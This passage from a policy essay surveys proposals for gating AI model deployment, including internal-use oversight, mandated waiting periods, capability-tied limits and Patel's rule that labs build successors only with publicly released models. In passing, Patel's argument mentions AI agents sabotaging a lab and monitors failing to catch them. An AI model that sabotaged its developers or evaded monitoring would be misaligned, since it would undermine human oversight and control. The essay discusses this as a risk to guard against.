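Several proposals from 2025 and 2026 would add gates inside the lab, where the newest models are first used. Charlotte Stix and colleagues suggested in 2025 that labs borrow oversight methods from fields such as nuclear research and the handling of dangerous germs. Ziosi and colleagues, who describe this work, report that little is known about how labs decide on internal deployment. For public releases, they say different levels of risk may call for different strategies, including gradual release and restricted access.

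*Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* (Duan, Kara and colleagues, 2026) describes how evaluations at a gate before release can help decide the conditions of the release and the design of the safeguards, then help improve both afterwards. A bad result on a hacking test might therefore lead to vetted access and closer monitoring instead of a rejection.

Amodei proposes a legally required waiting period, initially of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a lab could not use a significantly more capable model to improve the abilities of future models. A government agency could lengthen the wait, and the government could also block public releases and internal use that posed an unacceptable risk. Anthropic is voluntarily trying a 14-day version. Lifland estimates that the longer wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months if it began in January 2027 and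 covered every improvement. The 14-day wait would delay it by about two weeks if applied throughout the same period.

Lifland supports waiting periods but wants longer ones, and would rather limit the computing power used for AI research than use gates that open when safety improves. Lifland still thinks the government should be able to block models, because the alternative is trusting companies to weigh the public's interest against their own.

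Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, favour gates tied to capability. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, 2026, they pair OpenAI's proposal for shared safeguard checks with limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The education researcher Stephen Downes (2026), in a commentary with the same title, called this a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. His criticism is harsh, but he has a point, because the limits would "evolve", and a limit that rises whenever labs approach it would not restrain them.

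The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, proposes making gradual release part of the gate. A lab could use a model to build its successor only after the public had used it for at least 90 days. Labs could take time to add safeguards before release, and the public version could refuse to do advanced AI research. Patel argues that a model too dangerous for the public is also too dangerous to build the next model, since monitors that miss a user making a weapon may also miss agents sabotaging the lab. Brinton, in *If it's not safe for the public*, similarly proposes that labs use only publicly released models for internal research, partly so that outsiders can see how capable the models are.

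Patel's argument is stronger for misalignment than for misuse. A model that does what its users ask may be safe with a few thousand known employees but unsafe with 500 million strangers if one of them wants to build a computer worm. Patel's rule would also give labs a reason to release models to the public sooner, because the 90 days would not start until they did. At Anthropic's recent pace of one model every 26 days, three models could be in their 90-day periods at once. But the rule would stop a lab from withholding a model from the public while using it privately to get ahead. When Anthropic paused general releases of new advanced models on November 30, the rule would also have kept it from using those models to build their successors.
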